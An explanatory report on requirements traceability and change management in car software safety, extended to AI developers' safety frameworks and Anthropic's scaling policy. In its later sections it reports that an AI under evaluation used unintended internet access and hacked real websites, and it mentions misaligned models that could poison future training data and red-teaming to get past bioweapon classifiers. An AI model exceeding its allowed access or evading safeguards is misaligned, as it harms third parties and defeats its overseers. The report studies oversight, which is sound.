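Under TAC.RL.1, a team may link reasonable clusters of items instead of individual ones. For example, it could link ten requirements on fault detection to a group of 15 tests. This saves work but can hide a gap. In the steering example, software requirement SSR-2 had no linked test. If the team had grouped it with SSR-1 and linked the pair to SSR-1's test, both would have looked covered. The assessor decides whether a cluster is reasonable. It probably is only if a reader can still tell which tests check which requirement.

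TAC.RL.2 allows a team to check links by hand at particular moments instead of having a tool maintain them. For example, someone might go through a spreadsheet of requirements and tests before each release. The links can go out of date between checks, so this suits a small project better than one with thousands of requirements across several suppliers. VDA QMC says the method has to be appropriate for the complexity.

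Under TAC.RL.3, a team doesn't need a formal review record to show consistency. Pair work, spot checks by colleagues or explanatory comments can be enough. VDA QMC reasons that Automotive SPICE requires a team to ensure consistency, but not to review it formally or document the review.

TAC.RL.3 seems sensible for an assessor who can interview the team. If two engineers wrote a requirement and its test together, they can explain how they chose the limit, and a signed form would add little. The rule works less well for a reader three years later, when both engineers have left. NVIDIA's process for ISO 26262, with its named reviewers and yes/no checklists, leaves that reader much more information. A supplier that must meet both standards can't rely on the lighter rule for its safety requirements.

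### Whether version 4.1 is final

VDA QMC circulated version 4.1 of the model as a preview dated 16 April 2026 and the guidelines as a review draft dated March 2026. Reviewers had until 12 May to comment on the guidelines. Harman counted about 300 comments from around 20 sources, so the final edition may word the three rules differently.

VDA QMC's *Project groups status* (2026) listed the guidelines as approved at the start of June. VDA's shop page, *Automotive SPICE Guideline Edition_2026* (2026), now offers the final edition for sale and describes version 4.1 of the model as published.

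In late July, VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE® Publications* page still listed version 4.0 and the second edition of the guidelines. In August, intacs' announcement of an October meeting for assessors, *Gate4SPICE Event*, still called the 4.1 release "forthcoming". Most likely, nobody had updated these pages, but the exact release date of the final model is unclear.

### Evidence that links help

VDA QMC lists many uses for bidirectional traceability, including measuring coverage, tracking progress and estimating what a change will cost. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but only a few studies have tried to measure one.

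Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed ran the best-known experiments. In *Assessing the Effect of Requirements Traceability for Software Maintenance* (2012), they gave 52 people real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects and provided trace links for half of the tasks. With links, participants were 21% faster on average and produced 60% more correct solutions than without them.

Mäder and Egyed extended the work to 71 people in *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?* (2015). The participants sketched their solutions on paper, so that the results would depend less on programming skill. With links, they were 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions. Together, those averages would mean about twice as many correct solutions per hour (1.5 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 2).

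This is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. Because the same people worked with and without links, differences in ability between two groups can't easily explain the result. But the links ran from requirements to code and helped people find the code they had to change. The experiments did not test whether links from requirements to tests help anyone notice a missing or unsuitable test. The participants also received links that somebody else had made.

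In *Preventing Defects* (2017), Patrick Rempel and Mäder studied finished software from 24 medium to large open-source projects. They measured how complete the links were for each of four development activities and used a regression to compare completeness with the rate of defects. For three of the four activities, projects with more complete links had significantly fewer defects.

Rempel and Mäder conclude that more complete traceability reduces defects. But the data could also be explained by careful teams both keeping better links and writing better code. Nobody assigned the projects to keep more or fewer links, so a regression can't fully separate the two explanations. The experiments make a causal effect more believable by showing one way links could prevent mistakes, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a real project.

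### What the links cost

*Software Traceability in the Automotive Domain* (2018), by Salome Maro, Jan-Philipp Steghöfer and Miroslaw Staron, lists 22 challenges in establishing and using trace links, collected from earlier literature reviews. The researchers found 17 of them in an automotive case study. Six challenges still had no solution. Problems in the general literature therefore also occur in the car industry, where standards have required links for years. These counts don't measure the money or time lost to these problems, and a case study can't establish how common each one is.

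Whether trace links save time overall depends heavily on how often people use them. Suppose a team spends 60 hours creating and checking links, and a typical maintenance task takes five hours without them. If links make people 24% faster, each task saves 1.2 hours, and the team recovers its time after 50 tasks. Counting the work of keeping the links up to date would raise the number of tasks, and counting the value of the extra correct solutions would lower it. If nobody changes the program, the links may never save as much time as the team spent on them.

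The person who records a trace link is often not the one who benefits from it. An engineer who records why a test has a limit of 1.2 seconds already knows the reason. The record helps whoever has to change the test later, so it is easy to skip under deadline pressure.

All of these studies predate AI coding agents. An agent can propose links and compare a requirement with its test, so links may now take less work to make. It can also search a large program for the relevant code without any recorded links, which may make them less useful for the tasks that Mäder and Egyed studied. Harman lists among the changes to the guidelines a new chapter to help assessors judge work produced with AI-assisted tools.

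### Better maintenance and safer cars

None of these studies measured accidents, injuries or dangerous failures. Mäder and Egyed measured speed and correctness. Rempel and Mäder counted defects, but most defects in ordinary software can't hurt anyone. Maro and colleagues studied how traceability is practised, not its effect on vehicles.

Links plausibly make cars safer too. In the steering example, an engineer who changes the torque sensor software could unknowingly weaken a safety mechanism, and a link to the safety requirement might prevent that. If the effect on correctness carries over to such changes, engineers would make fewer of these mistakes. This would not help with hazards the team had never identified.

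It would be difficult to test directly whether trace links make cars safer. Dangerous failures are rare, so a study would need a great many vehicles. It would also need a comparison group of similar cars developed without links, and there is no obvious one because manufacturers that follow ISO 26262 have to keep the links.

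## How a changed requirement is handled in a car project

A car's specification changes throughout development and often after the car is on sale. A supplier stops making a chip, a customer asks for a new function, or a test exposes a time limit that was wrong from the start. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly 65% of practitioners found managing requirement changes a significant challenge. Car makers can keep their trace links useful despite these changes because they compare each one with a baseline, which is a frozen set of versions.

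### Freezing a set of versions

VDA QMC defines a baseline as "a defined and coherent set of read-only information". For the steering system described earlier, baseline B1 might contain the circuit diagrams, the test reports, version 1 of every requirement and test, and version 2.3 of the software.

The frozen files must also be consistent with each other. Suppose the software team freezes its files on Monday, and the hardware team switches to a different sensor before freezing its own on Friday. Together, the two sets don't describe one product. Under the draft guidelines from VDA QMC, an assessor must lower a project's rating if the baselines of different disciplines are inconsistent or if there is no overall baseline.

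Clause 7 of ISO 26262 Part 8 and process SUP.8 in Automotive SPICE both cover this work, known as configuration management. Under SUP.8, the team decides which items to control, gives them properties such as a status and access rights, and needs a way to handle two people changing the same item at once. Eclipse S-CORE's *Configuration Management* extends this control to the tools and outside software libraries used to build the project's verification reports. This is sensible because a new compiler can turn the same source code into a different program.

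Nobody edits B1 once it is frozen. Approved changes go into a new baseline, B2, and B1 remains as the record of what the earlier tests checked.

### From a request to a decision

Clause 8 of ISO 26262 Part 8 divides change management into planning, change requests, analysis, evaluation, and implementing and documenting the change. SUP.10 in Automotive SPICE follows much the same order.

Suppose the supplier of the steering system's torque sensors stops making them, and the purchasing department proposes a replacement. The change request gets an identifier, CR-1, and records who asked for the change, why, and what its status is.

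Engineers then do an impact analysis to find out what the change would affect and what they would have to check again. VDA QMC expects them to consider side effects such as degraded functions, and a project that leaves these out can't get the top rating for its analysis. The engineers also set the acceptance criteria at this stage, which may include existing tests to rerun, new tests to write and documents to review. If the team chose the criteria after making the change, it could pick only the tests it expected to pass.

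Authorized people then approve or reject the request before anyone implements it. In many projects, they form a change control board. VDA QMC wants every affected discipline represented on the board but does not expect it to repeat the analysis. A weak analysis therefore leads to a poorly founded decision, and in that case the draft guidelines don't let an assessor rate the approval higher than the analysis.

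Eclipse S-CORE's *Concept Description* gives this authority to the project lead and the safety, security and quality managers. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Management Workflows* explains that the project also documents why it accepts or rejects a change. The reasons for a rejection are worth keeping because someone may propose the same sensor again two years later.

If the board approves the change, the team implements it, verifies the result and updates the affected documents. SUP.10 requires links in both directions between the request and every work product it affects. An engineer who later wonders why a time limit is 60 ms can follow the link to the request and read the reason. If a reported problem led to the request, the team must also link the two, and it can't close the problem while the request is open.

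Some problems need action before all these steps are complete. For example, a team may get special authorisation to disable a function immediately to prevent injuries. It must still reconcile the quick remedy with the permanent one.

### Reusing a function from an earlier car

Part 2 of ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2*, 2018) requires another impact analysis at the start of a project that builds on an existing product. One clause covers this analysis for the item, meaning the complete vehicle function, and a second covers reusing a single element of it.

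Applied FuSa's *Impact Analysis* (2025), a podcast episode for safety engineers, describes the three kinds of change that an impact analysis looks for. The requirements may have changed, for instance with a new safe state or fault tolerant time interval. The implementation may have changed, often because a manufacturer has replaced a microcontroller with a newer generation. Or the environment may have changed, because a sensor is mounted elsewhere in the vehicle or the function will operate at higher speeds.

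The last kind is easy to overlook because the parts and code can all be identical. If the steering team took its 100 ms limit from a car with a low top speed, the limit might be too long for a faster car, because in 100 ms a car travels 2.2 metres at 80 km/h and 3.6 metres at 130 km/h.

The analysis must establish how the differences affect safety and which safety activities the team has to carry out. The team can then reuse some earlier work. For any element carried over, the team also checks whether the old assumptions still hold and whether the documentation is good enough for the new project. When nothing needs to change, the analysis is the evidence for that and becomes part of the safety case.

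The draft third edition of ISO 26262 Part 8 exempts systems already released for production, but it covers later alterations to them, with the safety work adjusted to fit each alteration.

### Following the links from a new sensor

The original steering software reports a fault after three consecutive sensor disagreements, 10 ms apart. The replacement sensor in CR-1 delivers a reading every 30 ms, which would raise the detection time from 30 to 90 ms.

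The change begins at software requirement SSR-1, which sets the comparison interval. Under Eclipse S-CORE's *Impact Analysis Template*, engineers use the existing links to find the affected work products. *ProMoTA* (2026) presents a tool for such analyses and describes a search that follows both direct and indirect connections from the changed element.

The links from SSR-1 go up to TSR-1 (detect a fault within 30 ms), FSR-1 (end unintended torque within 100 ms) and safety goal SG-1. The links from FSR-1 also go down to TSR-2 (cut the motor's power within 20 ms) and the two requirements under it, SSR-2 and HSR-1. Each requirement is linked to its tests, so the search reaches all seven requirements and, now that the team has added the missing link to T-8, all eight tests.

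The team marks every item it has reached from the changed requirement as suspect, meaning that earlier conclusions about the item may no longer hold. The team removes the mark when a reviewer finds that the change doesn't affect the item, or when the item passes a new test. This method is common, and many requirements tools support it, but a spreadsheet also works.

TSR-2 is marked because it shares with TSR-1 the 100 ms that FSR-1 allows, even though the new sensor has nothing to do with cutting the motor's power. A team that needs to save time would want to look at TSR-2, but a search that only went upwards from SSR-1 would never reach it.

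When the reviewer gets to FSR-1, they add the two times and get 90 + 20 = 110 ms, which is 10 ms over the limit. *Ontology-supported Design Parameter Management for Change Impact Analysis* (2026) proposes recording expert knowledge about design parameters alongside the trace links. If the team had recorded that the limit applies to the sum of the two times, software could have flagged the 110 ms as soon as someone entered the new interval.

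### Rejecting the change or altering the design

The board can't approve CR-1 as it stands. It can reject the request, or the engineers can look for a design that meets the limit:

| Option | Detection | Reaction | Total | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sensor, no other change | 90 ms | 20 ms | 110 ms | Violates FSR-1 |
| New sensor, report after two disagreements | 60 ms | 20 ms | 80 ms | More false alarms |
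| New sensor, faster disconnection | 90 ms | 10 ms | 100 ms | New power electronics, no margin |
| Different sensor with a reading every 20 ms | 60 ms | 20 ms | 80 ms | Another search for a supplier |

Reporting after two disagreements may be the easiest change to make, since it alters only one number in the software, but it could cause far more false alarms. Suppose electrical noise makes one comparison in a thousand disagree at random. Three disagreements in a row would then occur by chance about once in a billion comparisons, or once in roughly 2,800 hours of driving at the old interval of 10 ms. Two in a row would occur about once in a million comparisons, or once in roughly eight hours at 30 ms intervals. Each time, the driver would suddenly lose power assistance without a real fault, which could also be dangerous. Engineers would miss this side effect if they checked only the 100 ms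 limit.

The team would need new evidence about the vehicle before it could raise the limit in FSR-1 to 110 ms, because a slower sensor doesn't give the driver any more time.

### What the team has to check again

Suppose the board rejects CR-1 and approves CR-2, for the sensor with a reading every 20 ms. Every item linked to SSR-1 is still suspect, and so are the analyses and arguments that rely on the old sensor. The team works through them:

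| Reopened item | What the review finds | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| SSR-1 | The interval rises from 10 to 20 ms | Approves a new version, adapts and reruns T-6 |
| TSR-1 | The limit rises from 30 to 60 ms | Changes the pass limit in T-3 and T-4, reruns both |
| FSR-1 | The wording stands, since 60 + 20 = 80 ms | Reruns T-2 |
| SG-1 | The wording stands | Reruns T-1 in a car with the new sensor |
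| TSR-2, SSR-2 and HSR-1 | The change doesn't affect them | Keeps the results of T-5, T-7 and T-8 |
| Hazard H-1 and its ASIL | The ratings don't depend on the sensor | Records the reason |
| Failure analysis and fault tree | The new sensor may fail in other ways or more often | Redoes the parts about the sensor |
| Safety case | It cites the old limits and test reports | Revises the argument and the references |

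The team can keep the results for TSR-2 and the requirements below it only if the shut-off code and the power electronics are the same versions as before. Until the team reruns the other tests, only three of the seven requirements have a current result, so forward coverage falls from 100% to 43%, while backward coverage stays at 100%.

If an engineer forgot to update T-3, the team would soon notice, because a detection time of 60 ms fails the old limit of 30 ms. A missed update is harder to notice when the change tightens a limit, because a test with the old, looser limit can keep passing a product that no longer meets its requirement.

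Engineers can also easily forget to update the fault tree. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Bate, 2014) gives the example of a component whose reliability figure comes from life tests. Engineers use that figure in a failure modes and effects analysis, then use the results in a fault tree. If they replace the component, the fault tree is out of date even though nobody has edited it.

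Bate proposes adding a version number wherever the safety argument refers to a development document. If the argument cites version 1 of TSR-1 and the current version is 2, software can flag the evidence that depends on TSR-1, but a person still has to decide whether the difference matters.

Knowing why the system changed helps with that decision. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023) proposes linking the software, the nodes of a fault tree and the evidence in a safety case, and attaching the reasons for each change to the case. A safety engineer who reads that the old sensor went out of production can concentrate on how the new one differs. If the old sensor had been replaced because of a dangerous failure, the engineer would also want to know whether the new one fails in the same way.

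### Missing links and coarse links

Many cars also use the steering torque sensor to judge whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Suppose the lane-keeping system does this and expects a reading every 10 ms. If nobody recorded that dependency, the search from SSR-1 never reaches the lane-keeping system, so the team clears every suspect item and still releases a car with a fault.

Gaps like this are common. *Understanding the Challenges of Deploying Live-Traceability Solutions* (2023) notes that many projects end up with incomplete and inaccurate links, although many safety-critical fields need nearly all links to be recorded. If a product has 200 dependencies and the team has recorded 95% of them, ten are missing, and the search does not show which ones.

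*When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) reports that a research project at a company failed because links between documents from different development phases were missing. It recommends choosing carefully which links to maintain, with particular attention to those from requirements to test cases. That is realistic for a large project, but a team that followed this advice might well leave out the link between two functions in the lane-keeping example.

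Engineers therefore need other ways to find dependencies. A member of the change control board from the lane-keeping team might recognise the sensor. A text search can also help. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) gives an example in which a change concerning a particular set of documents affects every requirement that mentions them. Either method can miss a dependency that crosses a company boundary. Eclipse S-CORE analyses changes at the level of modules and components, so the company that builds its software into a vehicle has to examine the effects on the complete function.

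Links can also be too coarse. If the safety case has a single link to "the steering software", correcting a spelling mistake in a diagnostic message reopens the entire argument. After a few dozen such alarms, reviewers may start to clear suspect items without reading them.

A contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) suggests finer links, so that a change reopens only the part of the safety case that depends on it. It also suggests adding notes to the links about which changes matter, which might allow the team to ignore a change of name, for example. Both measures reduce unnecessary work, but finer links take more effort to maintain, and a wrong note can hide a change that matters. For an ASIL D function, it seems better to reopen too much of the safety case than too little.

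### Software updates after the sale

In many countries, an authority must confirm that a new car model meets the regulations before the maker can sell it. This is called type approval. A later software update could change an approved car in ways the authority never examined.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), which entered into force on 22 January 2021, deals with this problem. It requires manufacturers of cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates to have a software update management system. According to itemis, a software company, it covers updates by cable in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

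The regulation identifies approved software by an RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), which the manufacturer assigns and an inspector can read from the vehicle. In an example from UL, a testing and certification company, the number for steering software would begin with "RX79", because UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering, and an identifier for the software version would follow. The manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions belong to each RXSWIN, so the number works rather like the label on a baseline.

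Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects an existing approval. This includes checking whether the documents behind the approval need to change and whether the approval tests still cover the updated vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer applies for an extension or a new approval, as Zastrow (2021) of the car maker Stellantis shows in a presentation.

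Suppose the original steering system gives too many false alarms in cold weather, and the manufacturer wants to send out an update that waits for four disagreements instead of three. Detection would take 40 ms and the total would be 60 ms, well within FSR-1's limit, although the team would have to revise TSR-1. The update may also affect the steering approval, depending on what the approval documents contain. The manufacturer needs to analyze both, because an update can meet all the company's own safety requirements and still need an extension of the approval, or break FSR-1 without affecting the approval.

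The rules for approved software are changing. Amendments to Regulation No. 156 became binding on 4 June 2026, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2025), which tracks vehicle regulations, says they update the provisions on the RXSWIN. An action plan from February 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA* (2026), proposes a numbering system for approval extensions that would take account of software updates.

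Regulators are also considering whether to add software identification to other UN regulations. In a February 2026 meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), OICA, the international association of car makers, doubted that this would add much and warned of circular references between those regulations and No. 156. A proposal to amend all the relevant regulations on automated driving, steering and similar systems is still before the responsible UN working party.

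## The case for treating AI commitments as traceable requirements

When the steering team changed a sensor, it could find the tests to repeat because someone had recorded which requirement each test served. AI developers must also work out which tests to repeat whenever they release a model or rewrite a threshold, and some specialists want them to use the methods of older industries. SaferAI, a French non-profit, proposes risk management modeled on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Under its proposal, a developer sets limits on indicators of risk, such as a model's score on a dangerous task, and decides in advance how strong the safeguards must be once a model exceeds a limit. Researchers at the University of Oxford have compared safety frameworks with international risk management standards, also hoping to improve how developers manage risk.

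Trace links are a natural next step because a limit set in advance helps only if people can find the evaluation result to compare with it and see what the developer did afterwards.

### Gaps that links would expose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good framework to try this tracing on, because Anthropic also publishes long reports on how it applies the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems (those that act on aims their developers would reject) in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research and development.

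Linking each promise to its evidence could expose promises that have none. Anthropic promises to keep automatic filters (classifiers) on its models to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Yet it ran 133 million contractor chats with the filters off over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so a reader would also want to know whether anyone had granted one. If Anthropic had linked the promise to a regular check of every route into its models, the contractors' route should have shown up as an empty cell in the traceability table.

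Other tests are what NASA would call orphans, because they don't trace back to any commitment. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports results on several cybersecurity evaluations, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but none of the policy's four thresholds is about cyberattacks.

A result can also sit for a long time without leading to a decision. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic noticed this only during a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release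 stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If somebody had read the logs, a rule requiring a recorded decision for every unexpected result might have brought that change sooner.

### Matching the parts

The comparison between a car project and a safety framework works better for some parts than for others:

| Car project | Safety framework | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Risk domain, such as biological weapons | Partial |
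| Safety goal | Outcome that the developer considers unacceptable | Close |
| Requirement | Commitment and its capability threshold | Partial |
| Technical requirement with a measurable limit | None | Missing |
| Verification measure | Evaluation | Partial |
| Verification report | System card or risk report | Close |
| Safety case | Justification for releasing the model | Partial |

Risk domains are much broader than hazards. Unintended steering torque is one event, which engineers rate in one driving situation at a time, whereas "biological weapons" covers many different attacks. Anthropic gets closer to a list of hazards in its risk reports, where it divides misalignment into eight pathways, such as a model poisoning the training data of future models. (Anthropic also has "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. Despite the similar name, an ASL isn't a grade like an ASIL. In the current policy, it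 refers to a level of safeguards that the company already maintains.)

Unacceptable outcomes look a lot like safety goals. For instance, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using a model or stealing its weights. Like SG-1 in the steering example, this recommendation doesn't specify a method. But it is addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own, whereas a car maker must meet SG-1.

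Capability thresholds are harder to treat as traceable requirements. FSR-1 is a limit, so a car that takes 110 ms to end unintended torque violates it. A model can cross a capability threshold without violating a commitment, but its developer then has to respond. The trace therefore has to include evidence of whether the model crossed the threshold and evidence that the developer responded, because capability tests can show that a model is dangerous without showing anything about its safeguards.

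The missing layer is the most serious difference. In the steering example, engineers worked down from "no harmful torque" to "detect a torque fault within 30 ms", which a tester can measure. Anthropic's policy has no similar step between a threshold and a test score. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It had already dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. Readers therefore have to judge how well an evaluation fits a threshold with little help from the policy.

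Evaluations only partly match verification measures, because Automotive SPICE expects every verification measure to have pass/fail criteria, and a benchmark score often has none.

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, with most of what a car engineer would look for in a verification report. For each model in scope, the report must contain the evaluations, their results and the safeguards, and it must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

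To justify a release, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Unlike a car's safety case, this explanation doesn't have to show that the models meet a complete set of requirements, so Anthropic could release a model without claiming to have met every recommendation in its own policy.

### From the AI research threshold to a decision

The threshold for automated research and development makes a good worked example because Anthropic has given it unusually precise wording. The company's worry is that AI which speeds up AI research could cause all the other threats to develop very quickly. It considers the threshold met if either of these is true:

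- Substitution: its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- Acceleration: it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

To count as acceleration, the new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If the computing power used in training and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

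Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. They include Mythos 5 and a more capable system for internal use, called Model 2. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the sections with the relevant evidence. The chain looks like this:

| Step | Document and place | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Policy 3.4, pp. 8–9 | Automated AI research could speed up every other threat |
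| Threshold | Policy 3.4, pp. 9–10 | Substitution or acceleration |
| Duty to report | Policy 3.4, p. 12 | Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold |
| New wording | Risk Report, August 2026, p. 13 | Updated threshold |
| Model | Risk Report, August 2026, p. 15 | Coverage of unreleased models, such as Model 2 |
| Evidence on substitution | Risk Report, August 2026, sections 3.4.2 and 3.4.3 | How close the models are to replacing researchers |
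| Evidence on acceleration | Risk Report, August 2026, section 3.5.1 | Growth of capabilities over time |
| Decision | Risk Report, August 2026, section 3.5.1 | Growth is speeding up but has not doubled |
| Owner | Policy 3.4, p. 13 | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report |

To Anthropic's credit, an outsider can follow this chain, but they have to assemble it from two long documents. The evidence on substitution is also hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, but the policy doesn't give a score at which a model could "fully" replace them. That score might be 100%, or far lower if the remaining tasks were unimportant.

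The evidence on acceleration has a numerical target, but a single model's score can't show whether it has been met. Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of a general index of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz takes that to be about a month of progress and suspects that the score understates the model's capabilities. Estimating a rate of progress requires a baseline and the scores and dates of a series of models.

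Anthropic also decided not to release Model 2, but that decision doesn't trace back to this threshold, because Anthropic had concluded that the threshold hadn't been crossed. Mowshowitz can think of several good reasons for holding the model back, including that it may be highly specialised for internal work. A link from the decision to its reason would save readers from guessing.

### Two answers in two days

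Anthropic changed its answer on 10 November, when it stated in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses one model while the prospectus describes the expected course of Anthropic's research as a whole.

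The policy's wording supports this reading because acceleration counts if Anthropic observes *or expects* it. But tracing is harder because the acceleration test applies to the company's rate of progress, whereas a car's safety requirement applies to a particular product in a particular baseline. A table with one row per model would have no obvious place for the November determination, so a reader who looked up only Mythos 5.2 would find "not met" and miss that determination.

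The difference could affect what Anthropic has to do next. The policy requires outside review of a risk report that has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Read literally, this rule might not apply yet, because Anthropic's determination rests on models it expects to build. But elsewhere the policy lists outside review of risk reports among the measures planned for this threshold, without mentioning a particular model. Anthropic may well intend the stricter reading, but anyone filling in a trace table would have to ask Anthropic which one applies.

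The August result is also in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She relies on METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the twelve months before. The policy's baseline is instead the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI, so her argument would require showing that the earlier twelve months are a fair substitute.

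Outsiders can't check all of the evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Developers could similarly publish a record showing that a trace link exists and who has examined it, even when the evidence has to stay secret.

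### Applying the coverage measures

Coverage for this chain is calculated from two requirements, staying below the substitution test and staying below the acceleration test. Each requirement passes while Anthropic has current evidence that it is below that test. By Anthropic's judgement, both passed in August, so forward coverage was 2/2, or 100%. If a result counts only when the policy has a number to compare it with, substitution does not count as a pass and August coverage was 50%. The November determination removes the pass for acceleration, which reduces coverage to 50% on the first count and 0% on the stricter one.

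In the steering example, a fall in coverage meant that the team had tests to rerun. Here it means that Anthropic has crossed a threshold and that the other half of the commitment now matters. The policy lists five measures for that situation:

- ambitious research projects on security;
- comprehensive logging and analysis of internal AI development;
- systematic assessments of how its models behave;
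- internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own safeguards) that beats outside bug hunters;
- risk reports on all of this, with outside review.

A complete table would have a row for each of them.

Anthropic already publishes something close to such a row for its red-teaming goal. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set the goal on 19 February 2026 and completed it on 6 October, against a target date of 1 January 2027. It also gives the criterion and describes the test, in which Anthropic compared its automated system with bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

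Even this good link has a consistency problem. The roadmap goal is for the internal team to match or exceed the bug hunters at getting past classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The policy requires the team to do *better* than the bug hunters, and it covers deployment safeguards in general. A tie would meet the roadmap goal but not the policy. The actual result may satisfy both, but someone has to compare the two texts to find out.

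It is just as useful to trace a result back to the commitment. The August report says that Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. This finding fits best with the last part of the acceleration test, which is whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the faster progress. It doesn't show substitution, because writing code is only part of an engineer's job and the policy's test is whether the entire research staff could be replaced. It also doesn't measure acceleration, because a company can automate its coding and still make progress at the old pace. The finding therefore matters to the threshold only if progress has doubled.

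The three published results are the code figure, the substitution score and the growth in capabilities. Tracing the code figure to a commitment raises backward coverage from 2/3, or 67%, to 100%. More usefully, readers learn that even if Claude wrote all of Anthropic's code, this figure alone wouldn't put the company over the threshold.

The system card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, is easier to follow. Anthropic explains on page 34 how it interprets the threshold, and the task-based evaluations begin on page 35.

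### What each link should record

A useful record doesn't have to be long. This one is for an invented model and an invented set of research tasks:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment and version | Policy 3.4, automated R&D, substitution |
| Model snapshot | M-7, frozen on 1 July |
| Evaluation version and settings | Research tasks 2.1: 40 tasks, eight hours each, no internet |
| Result with uncertainty | 25 of 40 tasks, or 63% (95% interval: about 48% to 78%) |
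| Pass criterion | Below 90%, set on 1 May |
| Decision | Threshold not met, internal use continues |
| Owner | Responsible Scaling Officer |

The uncertainty doesn't change this decision, because the whole interval is below 90%. If the criterion were 70%, the score would still pass, but the interval would extend above 70% and the owner would have a reason to run more tasks. On Anthropic's own test of how well a model can stand in for researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Without an interval for each score, a reader can't tell whether the newer model is worse at this or the difference is noise.

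The version of the commitment matters because the same result can count under one wording and not under another. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress.

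Those two readings differ greatly. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work perhaps tenfold to double overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times, and by more as the easy discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. In Cotra's model, that is roughly what a doubling of overall progress would require, although it is six times a limit of two if the figures are compared directly.

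An evaluation result should be traced to a model snapshot, not just a product name. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are two configurations of the same underlying model, so a result for one may not hold for the other (Anthropic, 2026). Their system card also shows why the version of the evaluation matters. Anthropic had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, then corrected the description after finding that the runs behind the published scores did not yet include the change.

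Another correction in that system card changed the executive summary's risk level from "low" to "very low" to match section 2.4. An Automotive SPICE assessor would accept such an entry as evidence of consistency. A trace record could have a similar entry, with a sentence on why the evaluation is relevant to the commitment and the name of the person who checked.

The pass criterion needs a date so that readers can see whether the developer chose it before or after seeing the result. The owner answers questions about anything unclear in the record and must reopen it when the model or the commitment changes.

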